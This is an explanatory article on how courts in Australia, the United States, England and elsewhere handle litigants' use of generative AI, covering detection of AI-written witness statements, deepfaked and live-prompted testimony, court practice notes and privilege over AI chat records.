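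Some courts give their judges a list of signs of AI use. In March 2025, the New South Wales Civil and Administrative Tribunal (NCAT), which hears tenancy disputes and small consumer claims, issued guidelines to its members listing seven "red flags". Five concern the law, such as citations to cases that do not exist or are from the wrong country. Only the last two could apply to factual testimony, such as a tenant's account of a leak. They are "non-specific, repetitive language" and expressions or spelling more closely associated with other jurisdictions. The guidelines treat these signs as a reason to make further inquiries, not as proof.

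Lawyers also look for signs of AI writing. rradar mentions long dashes and American spellings, but notes that users can easily change them and that people also write that way without AI. David Robinson, a family lawyer, told the Law Gazette that he looks for long, waffly emails, American legal principles, and incorrect details and evidence. Incorrect details are the most useful of these signs for judging testimony, because they matter whoever wrote them.

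Several of the other signs are likely to mislead judges about people writing in a second language. Someone who learned American English in Manila will write "color" in a Sydney tenancy claim. Someone with a limited vocabulary will repeat phrases, and may copy stiff, general sentences from a template because they are safe. The husband in Singapore switched between "I" and the third person, but a nervous litigant could do the same without AI after reading a few court documents, where parties are called "the applicant" or "the husband".

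People who write in a second language also have one of the best reasons to use an assistant. Dundas Lawyers' *AI evidence misleading Court* reports that in June 2026 an Australian judge, Symons, dismissed an employment claim by a self-represented litigant, Weiman Ba, and warned about the risks of AI. But Swaab's *More AI slop in the Fair Work jurisdiction* reports that the judge also acknowledged why a chatbot would appeal to a litigant whose first language is not English. Such a litigant may meet suspicion for odd English when writing alone or for overly polished English when using AI.

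Nobody seems to have tested how well judges can pick out AI-written witness statements. In Doughty Street Chambers' commentary on *Godwin*, the barrister increasingly doubts that people or current software can reliably tell whether someone used AI in a legal document, and how much. An admission, a clear record of the drafting or some obvious sign would settle it, but the barrister fears that without one, parties will end up in costly side disputes about who wrote what.

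Software may do better than that on some documents. The program that Shah and Levy used rarely mislabeled older federal complaints as AI-written, but that result may not hold for a tenant's statement written in a second language. Even a perfect detector could not show a judge whether the assistant had corrected the spelling or supplied the date.

### When a third of the flags are wrong

A judge who is usually right about AI writing can still be wrong about many of the people they suspect. Suppose litigants used AI to write 180 of 1,000 statements, matching the 18% of complaints from early 2026 that Shah and Levy's software flagged. Suppose also that the judge flags 90% of the AI-written statements and 10% of the rest. These two rates are invented, and 90% is probably generous.

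| | AI-written | Written without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 162 | 82 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 738 | 756 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 244 statements and is wrong about 82 of them, about a third. Far more statements are written without AI than with it, so even a small error rate on them produces many mistakes.

The mistakes may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose second-language writers produced 200 of the 820 statements written without AI, and the judge wrongly flags 25% of theirs and 5% of everyone else's. That makes 50 wrong flags for second-language writers and 31 for the other 620. The total is almost the same as before, but about a quarter of the honest writers now receive most of the wrong flags.

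As more people use AI, a flag becomes more likely to be right. If litigants had used AI for 500 of the 1,000 statements, the judge would flag 450 correctly and 50 wrongly. But the judge would then have flagged half the statements, which doesn't help much in deciding which ones to question.

More importantly, an AI-written statement may be true. Suppose that 10% of AI-written statements contain a lie, compared with 5% of others. There is no evidence for these figures either, and the real difference could be smaller or reversed. About 20 of the judge's 244 flagged statements would then contain a lie, as would about 39 of the 756 unflagged ones. A judge who gave less weight to every flagged statement would penalise more than 200 truthful people and still miss most of the lies.

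So a judge's suspicion that an assistant wrote the tenant's statement is weak evidence about whether the tenant rang on 3 March. The judge would learn far more by asking for the phone bill or the tenant's first notes, and this would help just as much with a statement that nobody suspects of being AI-written.

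## What happens when a witness is prompted live or faked?

Questioning a witness, about a date for example, is a useful test only if the witness is the one answering. With live prompting, the answer comes from a person or program that the judge can't see, and a faked witness can't answer at all. Judges have reacted more severely to both than to statements that an assistant polished, but a ban on live help can exclude people who need software to speak, read or follow a question.

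### A fake witness in a California housing case

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a landlord-tenant case in California, had no lawyer, according to Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025). In March 2025 they asked the court to decide the case in their favour without a trial. The evidence they filed included two videos that appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas speaking.

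Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious without special equipment. Her order, quoted by eDiscovery Today, a news site about electronic evidence, describes a looping picture, a flat voice and lips that did not match the words. The plaintiffs had also filed what seemed to be a real recording of Haas. When the judge compared the three videos, she found the accent, gestures and word choice too different to belong to one person. In another exhibit, a man appeared in colour against the black-and-white background of a doorbell camera. At a June hearing, according to EDRM, an organisation for people who work with electronic evidence, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the doubtful exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

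Maridol Mendones tried to blame Haas for the video. In response, the judge cited its metadata, the technical details that a device stores with a recording. The metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running software years older than Apple's AI features, which also need a much newer phone. This is weaker evidence than the mismatched lips because it rules out only Apple's own AI tools. People can also edit metadata, so the judge said she was assuming it was accurate.

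In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end their case or refer them for prosecution. They contested her provisional ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September, and she dismissed the case. According to *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*, an article by the law firm PilieroMazza, she thought a fine would be too light and dismissal was proportional to the harm. She called a criminal referral "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial", presumably because a prosecution would not have repaired the civil case.

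The plaintiffs asked Kolakowski to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved that AI made the video. She refused on 6 November, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*, whose headline wrongly blames lawyers for the video. The plaintiffs' argument was hopeless for a video this bad, but would be harder to answer for a convincing one. Kolakowski also suspected several other exhibits, but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* relays an NBC News report that this may be one of the first documented deepfakes offered to a court as genuine evidence, and sensibly adds that it may only be one of the first that somebody caught.

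A judge who can't tell whether a video is real can still ask the witness to attend and answer questions. Suppose the tenant with the leaking ceiling has a neighbour who overheard the call to the landlord but won't come to court. A generated video of the neighbour would be false evidence even if every word in it were accurate, because the neighbour never said those words to the court. The tenant could instead write, "My neighbour told me she heard me on the phone to the landlord." An informal court can usually consider that statement, though it may give it little weight.

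### A voice in the witness's glasses

The English case of a prompted witness comes from a business court, and the witness had lawyers. In January 2026, Laimonas Jakstys gave evidence through an interpreter at a High Court trial in London about who owned a property company. Judge Agnello (2026), in *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors*, writes that he paused noticeably before each reply. After several questions, the opposing barrister said she could hear interference around him and asked whether he could take off his glasses. The interpreter, sitting beside him, could also hear the interference.

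Jakstys was wearing smart glasses. He removed them, and a few questions later somebody's voice came out loud from the phone in his jacket. His call log showed repeated calls that day with a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last at 13:27, three minutes before he was due in the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver he had rung to say he did not know when he would finish. He blamed the voice on ChatGPT. Later in the trial, his barrister told the court that Jakstys had reported being robbed of both his phones.

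The judge believed neither the taxi story nor the ChatGPT excuse, which was AI's only part in the case. She found that the call had stayed connected to the glasses while he testified and that someone was coaching him. The opposing barrister accused a Lithuanian lawyer watching by video link, but the judge did not need to decide who it was.

She rejected all of his evidence, and the glasses were only one reason. His witness statements were full of arguments he could not explain, and she concluded that other people had prepared them. He also said he could not read English, although he had signed several documents written in it. His solicitor had helped with the statements, which were supposed to follow Practice Direction 57AC, but they still were not in his own words.

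A witness who used a chatbot in the same way would need no accomplice and would leave no call log. But Jakstys's prompter may have known the dispute well, whereas a chatbot would have only the details the user had given it. If the tenant had uploaded the witness statement, the assistant would mostly repeat it, so the spoken answer would match the written one whether or not the tenant made the call.

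### ChatGPT at a deposition in Michigan

In a deposition, a lawyer for one side questions a witness under oath before trial, usually with no judge present, while someone records the answers. The lawyer can use the answers to prepare for trial, or to challenge the witness if their story later changes. Depositions are common in American federal cases and rare in small-claims courts.

In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented woman was suing the airline for employment discrimination. Her deposition had barely started when the two sides needed the judge, Susan DeClercq, to intervene. According to the court's account, quoted in Michael Berman's *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred* (2026), Delta's lawyer reported that Jones seemed to be reading from her screen and had admitted that ChatGPT was open. When asked whether she was entering information into it, Jones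 refused to answer and claimed attorney-client privilege, though she confirmed that she had no lawyer.

Jones told the judge that she was using ChatGPT to learn how to proceed legally, much as a lawyer in the room would object to questions. eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026) reports that she acknowledged using it to help her respond, which is slightly more than she admits in the passages Berman quotes.

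DeClercq told Jones that she could not use ChatGPT, another AI platform, "any other person, any other anything" to help her answer. The judge also rejected the claim of privilege, because Jones had no lawyer present and was not a lawyer herself.

This gave Jones roughly the same duty as any other witness, but less protection. A lawyer at a deposition may object to an unfair question but may not supply the answer. Jones had nobody to object for her. Since the judge barred only help with answering, she could perhaps still have asked ChatGPT whether a question was proper, but she would have had to type in the question, and the reply might well have included an answer.

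On 22 April 2026 DeClercq dismissed the case permanently because, for about a year, Jones had failed to produce documents, complete her written answers or sign medical authorisations. ChatGPT was not the reason. The judge had extended the deadlines, made allowances for the disabilities Jones described and warned her repeatedly that she would lose the case. DeClercq saw no point in a fine because Jones was too poor to pay the court's fees.

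### Why video makes prompting easier to hide

Jakstys was in the courtroom, with an interpreter close enough to hear the sound from his glasses. On a video call, the judge sees little more than the witness's head and shoulders, and the witness controls everything outside the picture. An assistant can pick up the question from the call's audio and display an answer just below the camera, so the witness appears to be looking at the judge. Pauses and eye movements prove little, because the connection may be slow and the witness may have the court documents open on the screen.

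At least one court has counted the risk of AI use against a remote deposition. In *Templeton v. Osceola* (March 2026), a federal case in Florida, the defendant objected that it could not monitor the plaintiff's use of AI over video. The court accepted that the plaintiff had a good reason to want a remote session but, as Berman reports, found the defendant's argument about AI more persuasive.

Requiring witnesses to attend in person is especially hard on people who are ill, live far away or have children to look after. A judge could instead ask the witness to share their screen, show the room or put the phone out of reach. An unexpected question may work better than any of these. If the judge asks what the tenant was doing just before ringing the landlord, an assistant that has only the statement must invent an answer, which may contradict a later one.

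Pauses alone are poor evidence of prompting. A tenant testifying by video who hesitates before every answer may be frightened or translating the question in their head. Agnello rejected the suggestion that interpretation explained Jakstys's long pauses, but she also had evidence from the call log and the voice heard coming from his jacket.

### Judge Rosenstengel's ban

A lawyer's use of AI in court led to a much wider ban in November 2026. Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in East St Louis, Illinois, was hearing an employee's claim that United States Steel had failed to accommodate a disability. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*, the employee's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, kept typing on his phone and reading out replies. He said he was using a closed system containing a decade of case records, which he had spent the previous night preparing.

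The judge told Applewhite to argue the case himself, but he kept using AI. She saw no sign that he stopped to check the replies. She later ruled for the company, for reasons she said were unrelated to his AI use, and found no invented citations in his written work. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that she did not punish Applewhite, who told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

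In an order dated 30 November, a US judge announced a change to her courtroom's guidelines. The new rule, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, says that lawyers and self-represented litigants may under "no circumstances" use AI while presenting an argument to the court or during trial. It applies only in her courtroom. In a footnote addressed to AI agents, she asks them to remind users who want legal analysis during a hearing that courts generally disapprove of this use.

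Rosenstengel's reasons apply better to lawyers than to self-represented litigants. She wrote that AI agents are not licensed attorneys, that they lack the human experience needed for an attorney's judgment, and that relying on them defeats the purpose of oral argument. But self-represented litigants have no licence either, and the law lets them argue their own cases. Applewhite's client depended on his professional judgment, while a litigant who reads out a chatbot's argument mainly risks their own case.

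Courts have a better reason to restrict AI during a litigant's testimony than during argument, because they need to know what the witness remembers. The ban applies to both, and a litigant would break it by asking an assistant to find one email among 300 pages or by asking it what to say. The rule doesn't seem to prevent anyone from bringing a page of notes they wrote with AI the night before. For a nervous tenant making an argument, those notes might provide most of the help that an assistant would give in court.

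### Litigants who need software to take part

The wording The Straits Times quotes has no exception for disability or language. A deaf litigant may rely on live captions, and someone who has lost their voice may type words for a computer to speak. Both tools may now use AI. Rosenstengel would probably not refuse captions to a deaf litigant, but given the words "no circumstances", the litigant would be wise to ask first.

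In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was 74 and representing himself, played a pre-recorded video to a New York appeal court. The court had allowed the video because he had medical problems after throat cancer, according to Black Enterprise's *Tech Founder Attempts To Use AI Lawyer To Argue His Appeal* (2025), but the speaker was "Jim", an AI-generated avatar. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels had the video stopped and told Dewald that he should have mentioned the avatar when he applied.

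Fortune (2025) reports that Dewald had hoped the avatar would present his case without his own mumbling and stumbling. The judge may have doubted his motives because he also ran a business that used AI to argue cases. She told him not to launch the business in her courtroom. He then had five minutes to speak for himself. Legal Cheek's *AI avatar lawyer barred from US court* describes him putting in an earbud, typing into his phone and repeating the avatar's words.

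The court had been willing to let Dewald present his case differently because of his illness. It objected mainly that he had not said an avatar would be speaking. He was presenting legal argument, so the episode doesn't settle whether a witness could testify through an avatar that spoke the witness's own words.

Courts have much more experience with interpreters. In the smart-glasses case, Agnello accepted that even a witness who speaks some English may use an interpreter to make sure they understand the questions and answer accurately. An interpreter replaces all of the witness's words but should not add to their meaning. Witnesses can abuse this arrangement. Agnello thought that another witness in the same trial understood the English questions perfectly well and used the translation time to compose his answers. She disbelieved him but did not suggest that courts should stop using interpreters.

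Judges could assess software in a similar way, by asking whether it adds anything to what the witness means. A synthetic voice that reads out exactly what the litigant types adds nothing. Captions affect how the litigant understands the question, so a mistake could lead to a wrong answer, but the judge can repeat the question. A translation program is riskier, because it might turn "early March, I think" into "in early March", and a judge who doesn't know the language would not notice. A human interpreter would be safer, but the court may not be able to provide one for a ten-minute eviction hearing.

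Help with memory is the hardest kind of help to separate from help with the answer. Courts often let witnesses look at a document to refresh their memory, and the other side can usually see it too. A tenant with a brain injury could reasonably ask to keep a diary or the original text messages on the screen. An AI summary of those messages would be easier to use, but it might repeat the mistake about 3 March. The landlord or the judge could correct that mistake by looking at the original message to the sister.

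## What do court rules allow?

A tenant who can't consult a chatbot during a hearing may have used one weeks earlier to write their statement. Courts disagree about whether this is acceptable. New South Wales forbids litigants from using AI to word their evidence, while a tribunal in Queensland accepts AI help if the witness makes sure the result is accurate. Some legal-help sites even suggest prompts.

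### The ban in New South Wales

The strictest rules are in the New South Wales Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts and reproduces it. Nobody may use generative AI, meaning software that creates new text, images or sound, to generate the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's written evidence. Each statement must include a declaration that AI was not used in these ways.

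The ban on diluting testimony also means an assistant may not make a witness sound less sure. If the tenant with the leaking ceiling remembers ringing the landlord on 20 March, the assistant may not change this to "around the middle of March".

The practice note permits some other help. Software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech, translates or formats a document does not count as generative AI. Litigants may use AI to make chronologies, summarise documents and write submissions, if they check the citations themselves. They may also use it for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement. The Supreme Court of NSW (2025) amended that sentence to clarify it shortly before the note took effect, but the note still gives no examples of such work. Asking an assistant which dates are missing from an account is probably preparatory, but asking it to turn the answers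 into paragraphs is not. Asking for an outline with a sentence about each event would be harder to classify.

SC Gen 23 allows AI-generated chronologies, and errors in them can end up in testimony. The tenant's wrong date first appeared in an AI timeline, as "3 March: tenant reports leak". The ban would keep out "I clearly remember", but the tenant could still copy the date into a handwritten statement and sincerely declare that AI had not generated its content.

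People without lawyers have to follow these rules too. The note refers to "unrepresented parties" several times, and the ban applies no matter who uses the software. The legal publisher By Lawyers also lists a supporting court rule, 35.3B, on generative AI in affidavits. The Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2025) extended SC Gen 23 to all that court's proceedings from 12 January 2026, including small claims, where there is ordinarily no cross-examination. A ban is easier to justify there because the witness may never be asked where a phrase came from. It is also harder on the litigant, because the written statement may be their only chance to tell the judge what happened.

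Tenancy cases go to the state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal (NCAT). Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), also called Procedural Direction 7, has applied to all NCAT cases since 7 April 2025. The direction is based on SC Gen 23 and has almost the same ban, but it omits the sentence about preparatory work. This omission may matter little, because parties can still use AI for chronologies and summaries. The direction also does not require a declaration, so a tenant who has never heard of the ban is not alerted to it when signing.

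In exceptional cases, a party may ask NCAT for permission to use AI on an attachment to a statement, but the direction has no such exception for the statement itself. The Tenants' Union of NSW's *NCAT’s procedural direction about Generative AI* (2026) warns that asking may not be worth the trouble.

The ban may change. The state's chief justice opened a review in November 2025 and invited submissions from the legal profession, although the ban also applies to non-lawyers (Bell, 2025). In June, *Artificial Intelligence* (UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 2026) still listed the note as under review. In September, *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026) described the declaration as mandatory.

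Ireland's High Court has since adopted a similar rule. According to Mondaq's *New High Court Practice Direction On The Responsible Use Of GenAI*, since 1 September 2026, affidavits and witness statements in the court's civil cases must declare that AI did not generate or rephrase the evidence. The rule covers self-represented litigants, but most disputes over deposits are not heard in the High Court.

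### Courts that hold the litigant responsible

Queensland's tribunal, QCAT, tells litigants that AI can help them organise facts and improve grammar, tone and vocabulary. Anyone who uses it for a witness statement must make sure everything in the statement is accurate. So a tenant in Coolangatta, Queensland, may ask an assistant for better vocabulary, which isn't allowed a few streets away in Tweed Heads, New South Wales. QCAT also warns that chatbots do not distinguish facts from inferences. The assistant made this mistake when it inferred from a message to the tenant's sister that the tenant had told the landlord.

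The rules of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia fall between those of the two states. The *FCFCOA Practice Direction*, issued on 29 May 2026, covers self-represented litigants and calls for caution when they use AI for affidavits. The content must come from the witness's own knowledge and be in the witness's own words. Whole paragraphs written by an assistant seem unlikely to meet that test, so the safest uses are probably ordering events and correcting errors. Litigants do not have to disclose AI use unless the court asks, but they should be able to explain which tool they used and how they checked the output.

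The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which reviews Australian government decisions on matters such as visas and child support, issued its own rules on 20 August that prohibit anyone from using AI to "make up, exaggerate, change, or add to" a person's evidence. The tribunal evidently accepts some editing, although "change" would literally include any rewording. Its examples of adequate disclosure include a statement in which AI translated some parts and improved the grammar.

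The tribunal adapted its rules from the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026). Both require disclosure if AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relied on to state a fact, which would seem to cover an AI timeline of text messages. Under this rule, the tenant in the leaking ceiling case would have to mention the timeline, and somebody might then compare it with the message to the sister. Disclosure could therefore expose an error that would go unnoticed under the New South Wales ban.

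In British Columbia, rule 8.3(9) of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Standard Rules* (2026) forbids "false or fabricated evidence, including evidence created or altered by an artificial intelligence tool". This is more naturally read as a ban on false evidence, however a party makes it, than as a ban on all evidence altered by AI. The tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* supports that reading, because it describes AI-created evidence as an example of "fake evidence". On that reading, a litigant could use AI to improve the grammar of a true statement. A party who submits false AI evidence may have to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensate them for their time, and giving the tribunal false or misleading information is an offence.

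The Courts of New Zealand have had AI guidelines for people without lawyers since December 2023. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) point out that chatbots, unlike lawyers, have no professional obligations. The Tenancy Tribunal published its own guidelines in 2026, after long AI-generated claims delayed its work. According to The Lawyer Mag, these cover AI's benefits and risks. David Faulkner of Property Brokers said they mostly restate existing law, including the risk of paying costs for a frivolous claim.

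### Guidance and prompts in the United States

American rules vary by court and sometimes by judge. Many concern legal argument. A federal court rule in northern Texas, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, requires anyone who prepares a brief with AI to disclose this on its first page. The Council also quotes an order by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, that covers any "paper filed with the Court", including papers from people without lawyers. Filers must identify which parts AI generated and which tool they used. The order seems to cover affidavits, although it also requires a check of citations, which would do little to verify a witness's memory. Judge Rosenstengel's ban in Illinois applies to AI use during argument and trial, not to statements written beforehand.

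State courts have published advice for people without lawyers. A tip sheet from California Courts (2025) tells litigants to make sure the court allows AI. It also makes them responsible for the accuracy of all their court papers, even if AI helped prepare them. That responsibility would cover an affidavit as well as a legal argument. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) describes courts that give such guidance without endorsing any particular tool. A subcommittee advising the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) worries that polished AI text may give people false confidence and lead them to go without human help they urgently need.

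OregonLawHelp is more encouraging and offers a prompt for writing a statement that a debt is too old to collect. But it is a legal-help site, not a court, so a litigant who copies the prompt still needs to check the local rules. In New South Wales, for example, an assistant could write the argument that the debt is too old, but not the evidence for it, such as "I last paid in May 2017".

### England's unfinished review

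England has no specific rule on AI in witness statements. The White Book, a standard commentary on civil procedure quoted by the Civil Justice Council, says the existing requirement that statements be in the witness's own words "generally appears to preclude" using generative AI to draft them. That requirement does not seem to apply to most small claims.

The Council has proposed a clearer rule for lawyers. Those who help prepare a witness statement for trial would have to declare that AI had not generated, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the evidence. The wording closely follows SC Gen 23. For statements used at earlier stages, the Council would require only the name of the lawyer taking responsibility.

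The Council's review does not cover litigants in person. The Council considers them especially hard to regulate, because AI may improve their access to justice and they have no professional regulator. It suggests that a declaration of AI use could at least alert judges to possible errors, but concedes that litigants might ignore the requirement. It has not reached a final view. It says it would not want to discourage litigants in person from using AI translation if they can't pay for a translator.

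The Civil Justice Council's interim report is dated 17 February 2026, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, which listed no final report as of November. Even if the government adopts the report's proposals in full, they will give no guidance to a tenant without a lawyer.

The table compares the main rules that do apply to people without lawyers.

| Court or tribunal | May AI reword a witness's statement? | Must the litigant mention AI? |
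|---|---|---|
| NSW Supreme, District and Local Courts | No, apart from spelling, grammar, formatting and translation | Yes, by declaring that AI did not generate or reword the evidence |
| NCAT | No, with the same exceptions | No declaration required |
| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | Only with caution, and the words must remain the witness's own | Only if asked |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | Not if it changes, exaggerates or adds to the evidence | Yes, for translation and some other uses |
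| QCAT | Yes, if the witness makes sure it is accurate | Its public AI guide sets no such requirement |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Probably, if the evidence remains true | Rule 8.3 sets no such requirement |

### Can a court enforce a ban?

A court can enforce a ban against people who admit using AI or leave obvious traces, but probably not against many others. Mondaq's *Using AI In PIC Proceedings?* describes a 2026 case in which Sentinel Community Services, an employer represented by its own director, used AI for an appeal in the New South Wales Personal Injury Commission and did not declare it. The opposing insurer noticed one wrong case citation and several wrong references to statutes. The employer then admitted using AI and said it could not afford to keep paying lawyers. Those documents were legal argument, whereas the tenant's statement about the ceiling would contain no citations,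 so the landlord would have less to notice.

Many litigants will also break a ban without knowing it exists. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* cites a survey in which only 29.1% of Victorian lawyers had read the state courts' AI guidelines. People handling their first case are unlikely to be better informed. A required declaration could help if the court printed it just above the signature on its own form, where everyone would see it.

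A tenant willing to invent a phone call will presumably also sign a false declaration, so a ban mostly binds honest people. It may still stop some of them from swearing to details that an assistant supplied, but it puts honest litigants at a disadvantage against opponents who ignore it. If one parent obeys the ban and writes an awkward affidavit, and the other secretly uses AI to write a fluent one, the judge may find the second parent easier to follow.

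Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’*, reports that lawyers who break the New South Wales ban could face contempt proceedings and have the evidence thrown out. A tenant could lose a good case if their only statement were thrown out because software rephrased two sentences. The Administrative Review Tribunal can instead ask for a corrected document, request an explanation or direct the person to attend a hearing. It may also give the material less weight if the breach affects its reliability. These milder responses seem fairer because the consequence depends on what the AI did to the evidence.

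### Is it fair if lawyers can still write statements?

Under the New South Wales rules, a lawyer may not use AI to word a client's statement, but may still word it personally. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord who can't afford a lawyer therefore has neither a lawyer nor AI to help with the wording. The rules don't stop a friend from rewriting the statement, though, and a friend may slant it against the landlord more than a chatbot would.

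Neilson reports that Bell defended the ban to critics in 2024 as a way to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the legal profession. The charge of laziness fits poorly when a tenant is writing in a second language after work. The Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* warns of "contamination of witness statements" with material that is not properly evidence, a reason that applies better to people without lawyers. Courts can also reply that a lawyer has professional duties and can ask the client whether a sentence is true. That is reasonable, but it assumes that lawyers keep to what the witness told them, and English business judges introduced stricter rules partly because solicitors often had not.

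For a litigant who knows the exceptions, the ban is less severe than it first appears. A tenant with a leaking ceiling could dictate the story into a phone, have software transcribe it and correct the spelling, and use an AI chronology to put the events in order. The tenant would lose only the assistant's phrasing, and a judge can understand when the ceiling leaked without it.

The exceptions are hard to use in practice. A tenant who asks a general chatbot to fix the grammar may get back whole sentences reworded, which New South Wales forbids. Comparing the two versions line by line is difficult for the people who most need the correction. Translation causes a similar problem. New South Wales exempts it from the AI ban, the Administrative Review Tribunal requires disclosure, and the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia requires a certified translator or interpreter for material in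 another language. Some litigants can't afford a certified translator.

The family court tries to reduce one inequality by asking a side that has a suitable AI tool to offer to do tasks the other side would have to do by hand, such as drafting a joint chronology. This would save a parent without a lawyer hours of work, but the parent should check the draft carefully because the other parent's lawyer produced it.

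### Does disclosure invite prejudice?

Litigants have some reason to fear that admitting AI use will count against them, as it did for the two witnesses in *Godwin v Godwin*, so a disclosure rule could penalise those who obey it.

The Administrative Review Tribunal says that disclosure prevents the tribunal and other parties from being misled about how someone prepared the evidence. It also wants to learn how people are using AI so that it can improve its rules. Its model disclosures name the tool, describe what it did and identify who checked the result, all in a sentence or two. They are much more useful than "I used AI" alone, which doesn't show whether the tool corrected spelling or made up evidence.

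The Civil Justice Council worries that it may become difficult to say when somebody has used AI, because ordinary legal software increasingly includes it. For the documents that set out each side's case, the Council fears that detailed declarations of AI use would lead to more questions and delays. An argument about whether autocorrect counts, for example, could easily take up a ten-minute eviction hearing.

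The family court avoids some of this by requiring an explanation only when somebody asks for one. But that could also be unfair if judges mainly ask people whose writing seems too polished to be their own. A judge could avoid singling anyone out by asking every witness how they know the facts that matter, whether or not they used AI.

### Better forms and tools run by courts

Courts could also reduce the need for AI drafting by asking more specific questions about the evidence. A form for repair claims could ask when the tenant first told the landlord, whether that date is exact or approximate, and how the tenant knows it. The tenant could write "early March", tick "approximate" and attach the message to the sister. The form would also have to allow "I don't know" as an answer.

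British Columbia's tribunal already offers some of this structure. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's rules, a case manager may help the parties identify the relevant facts and narrow the issues before a decision. On most claims, each side's arguments are limited to 20,000 characters, or roughly 3,500 words, with a shorter limit for replies. The limit does not cover evidence, so a party could attach hundreds of pages. Parties must hand over relevant evidence even if it hurts their case, so a tenant would have to provide a phone bill that showed no call on 3 March. Hearings are generally in writing, but someone who has difficulty with language or literacy can ask to speak instead, which for some litigants would be better than having software write for them.

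A court could go further and run its own assistant, like the chat that Lauritsen and Westermann proposed for protection orders in Washington State. The court could build in safeguards such as open-ended questions and a saved copy of the litigant's first account. Both sides could use the same tool, and the judge would know how it worked. Judges have no such assurance about commercial assistants, which their makers can change at any time.

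A court that offered an assistant would have to take care to stay neutral. If the assistant told a tenant that an earlier phone call would increase the award, the landlord could fairly complain that the court was helping the tenant. The assistant could explain the law to both parties, but only after each had given a first account. People might also accept mistakes from an official tool more readily than from a chatbot.

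New South Wales would first need to decide whether its ban covered such a tool. Under SC Gen 23, using an assistant that only asked questions might count as preparatory work. NCAT's direction has no such exception, and neither rule exempts software run by the court. A statement that the assistant wrote from the tenant's answers would break the ban even if it was entirely true.

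## Can the other side see the AI conversation?

American judges have mostly let self-represented litigants in civil cases keep their AI conversations private. Most of these rulings come from trial courts in employment and business cases, and other judges need not follow them. English law is less clear, and the existing guidance looks less favourable to litigants.

The issue usually arises in discovery, the stage of an American case when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Small-claims courts generally allow little or no discovery, so a landlord in a deposit dispute may never be able to demand the tenant's AI conversations. Such a request is more likely in a contested divorce or a larger housing case.

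### What a lawyer's office keeps private

Suppose the tenant with the leaking ceiling asks a lawyer, "I think I rang in early March, but could it have been the 3rd?" The landlord will probably never hear about it. Privilege lets clients keep confidential conversations with their lawyers from the other side and the court, so that they can admit doubts and damaging facts while getting advice. Privilege has exceptions, including a lawyer's duty to reveal perjury.

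Work product is a separate American protection for material that someone prepares for litigation, such as a lawyer's notes from a witness interview. Neither protection covers the facts themselves, so the landlord can still ask the tenant under oath when the call took place.

An AI assistant is not a lawyer, so it is very hard to claim attorney-client privilege for a chat with one. The judges who have protected these chats have relied on the work-product doctrine.

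### Three rulings in early 2026

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on this question. One was Jed Rakoff in New York, who gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not told him to do this. The FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

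Rakoff held that privilege did not apply because Claude was not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose them to others, including regulators. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, but described this as "a closer call". He relied partly on the fact that Claude, when questioned by the government, replied that it was not a lawyer, which is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted from it. Work-product protection did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if they had told him to use Claude.

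The other ruling that day protected Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment case in Michigan. The companies she was suing wanted all documents and information about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Patti rejected the request both because it came too late and on its merits. He held that the material was work product and that Warner had not given up this protection by using ChatGPT. A party gives up the protection by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and the judge described AI programs as "tools, not persons".

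The same order protected the companies' reports of their in-house lawyers' interviews with witnesses. Warner received the witnesses' names and could have questioned them under oath, but could not see the reports. Patti observed that each side wanted the other's thought processes while hiding its own, and he did not give either side access.

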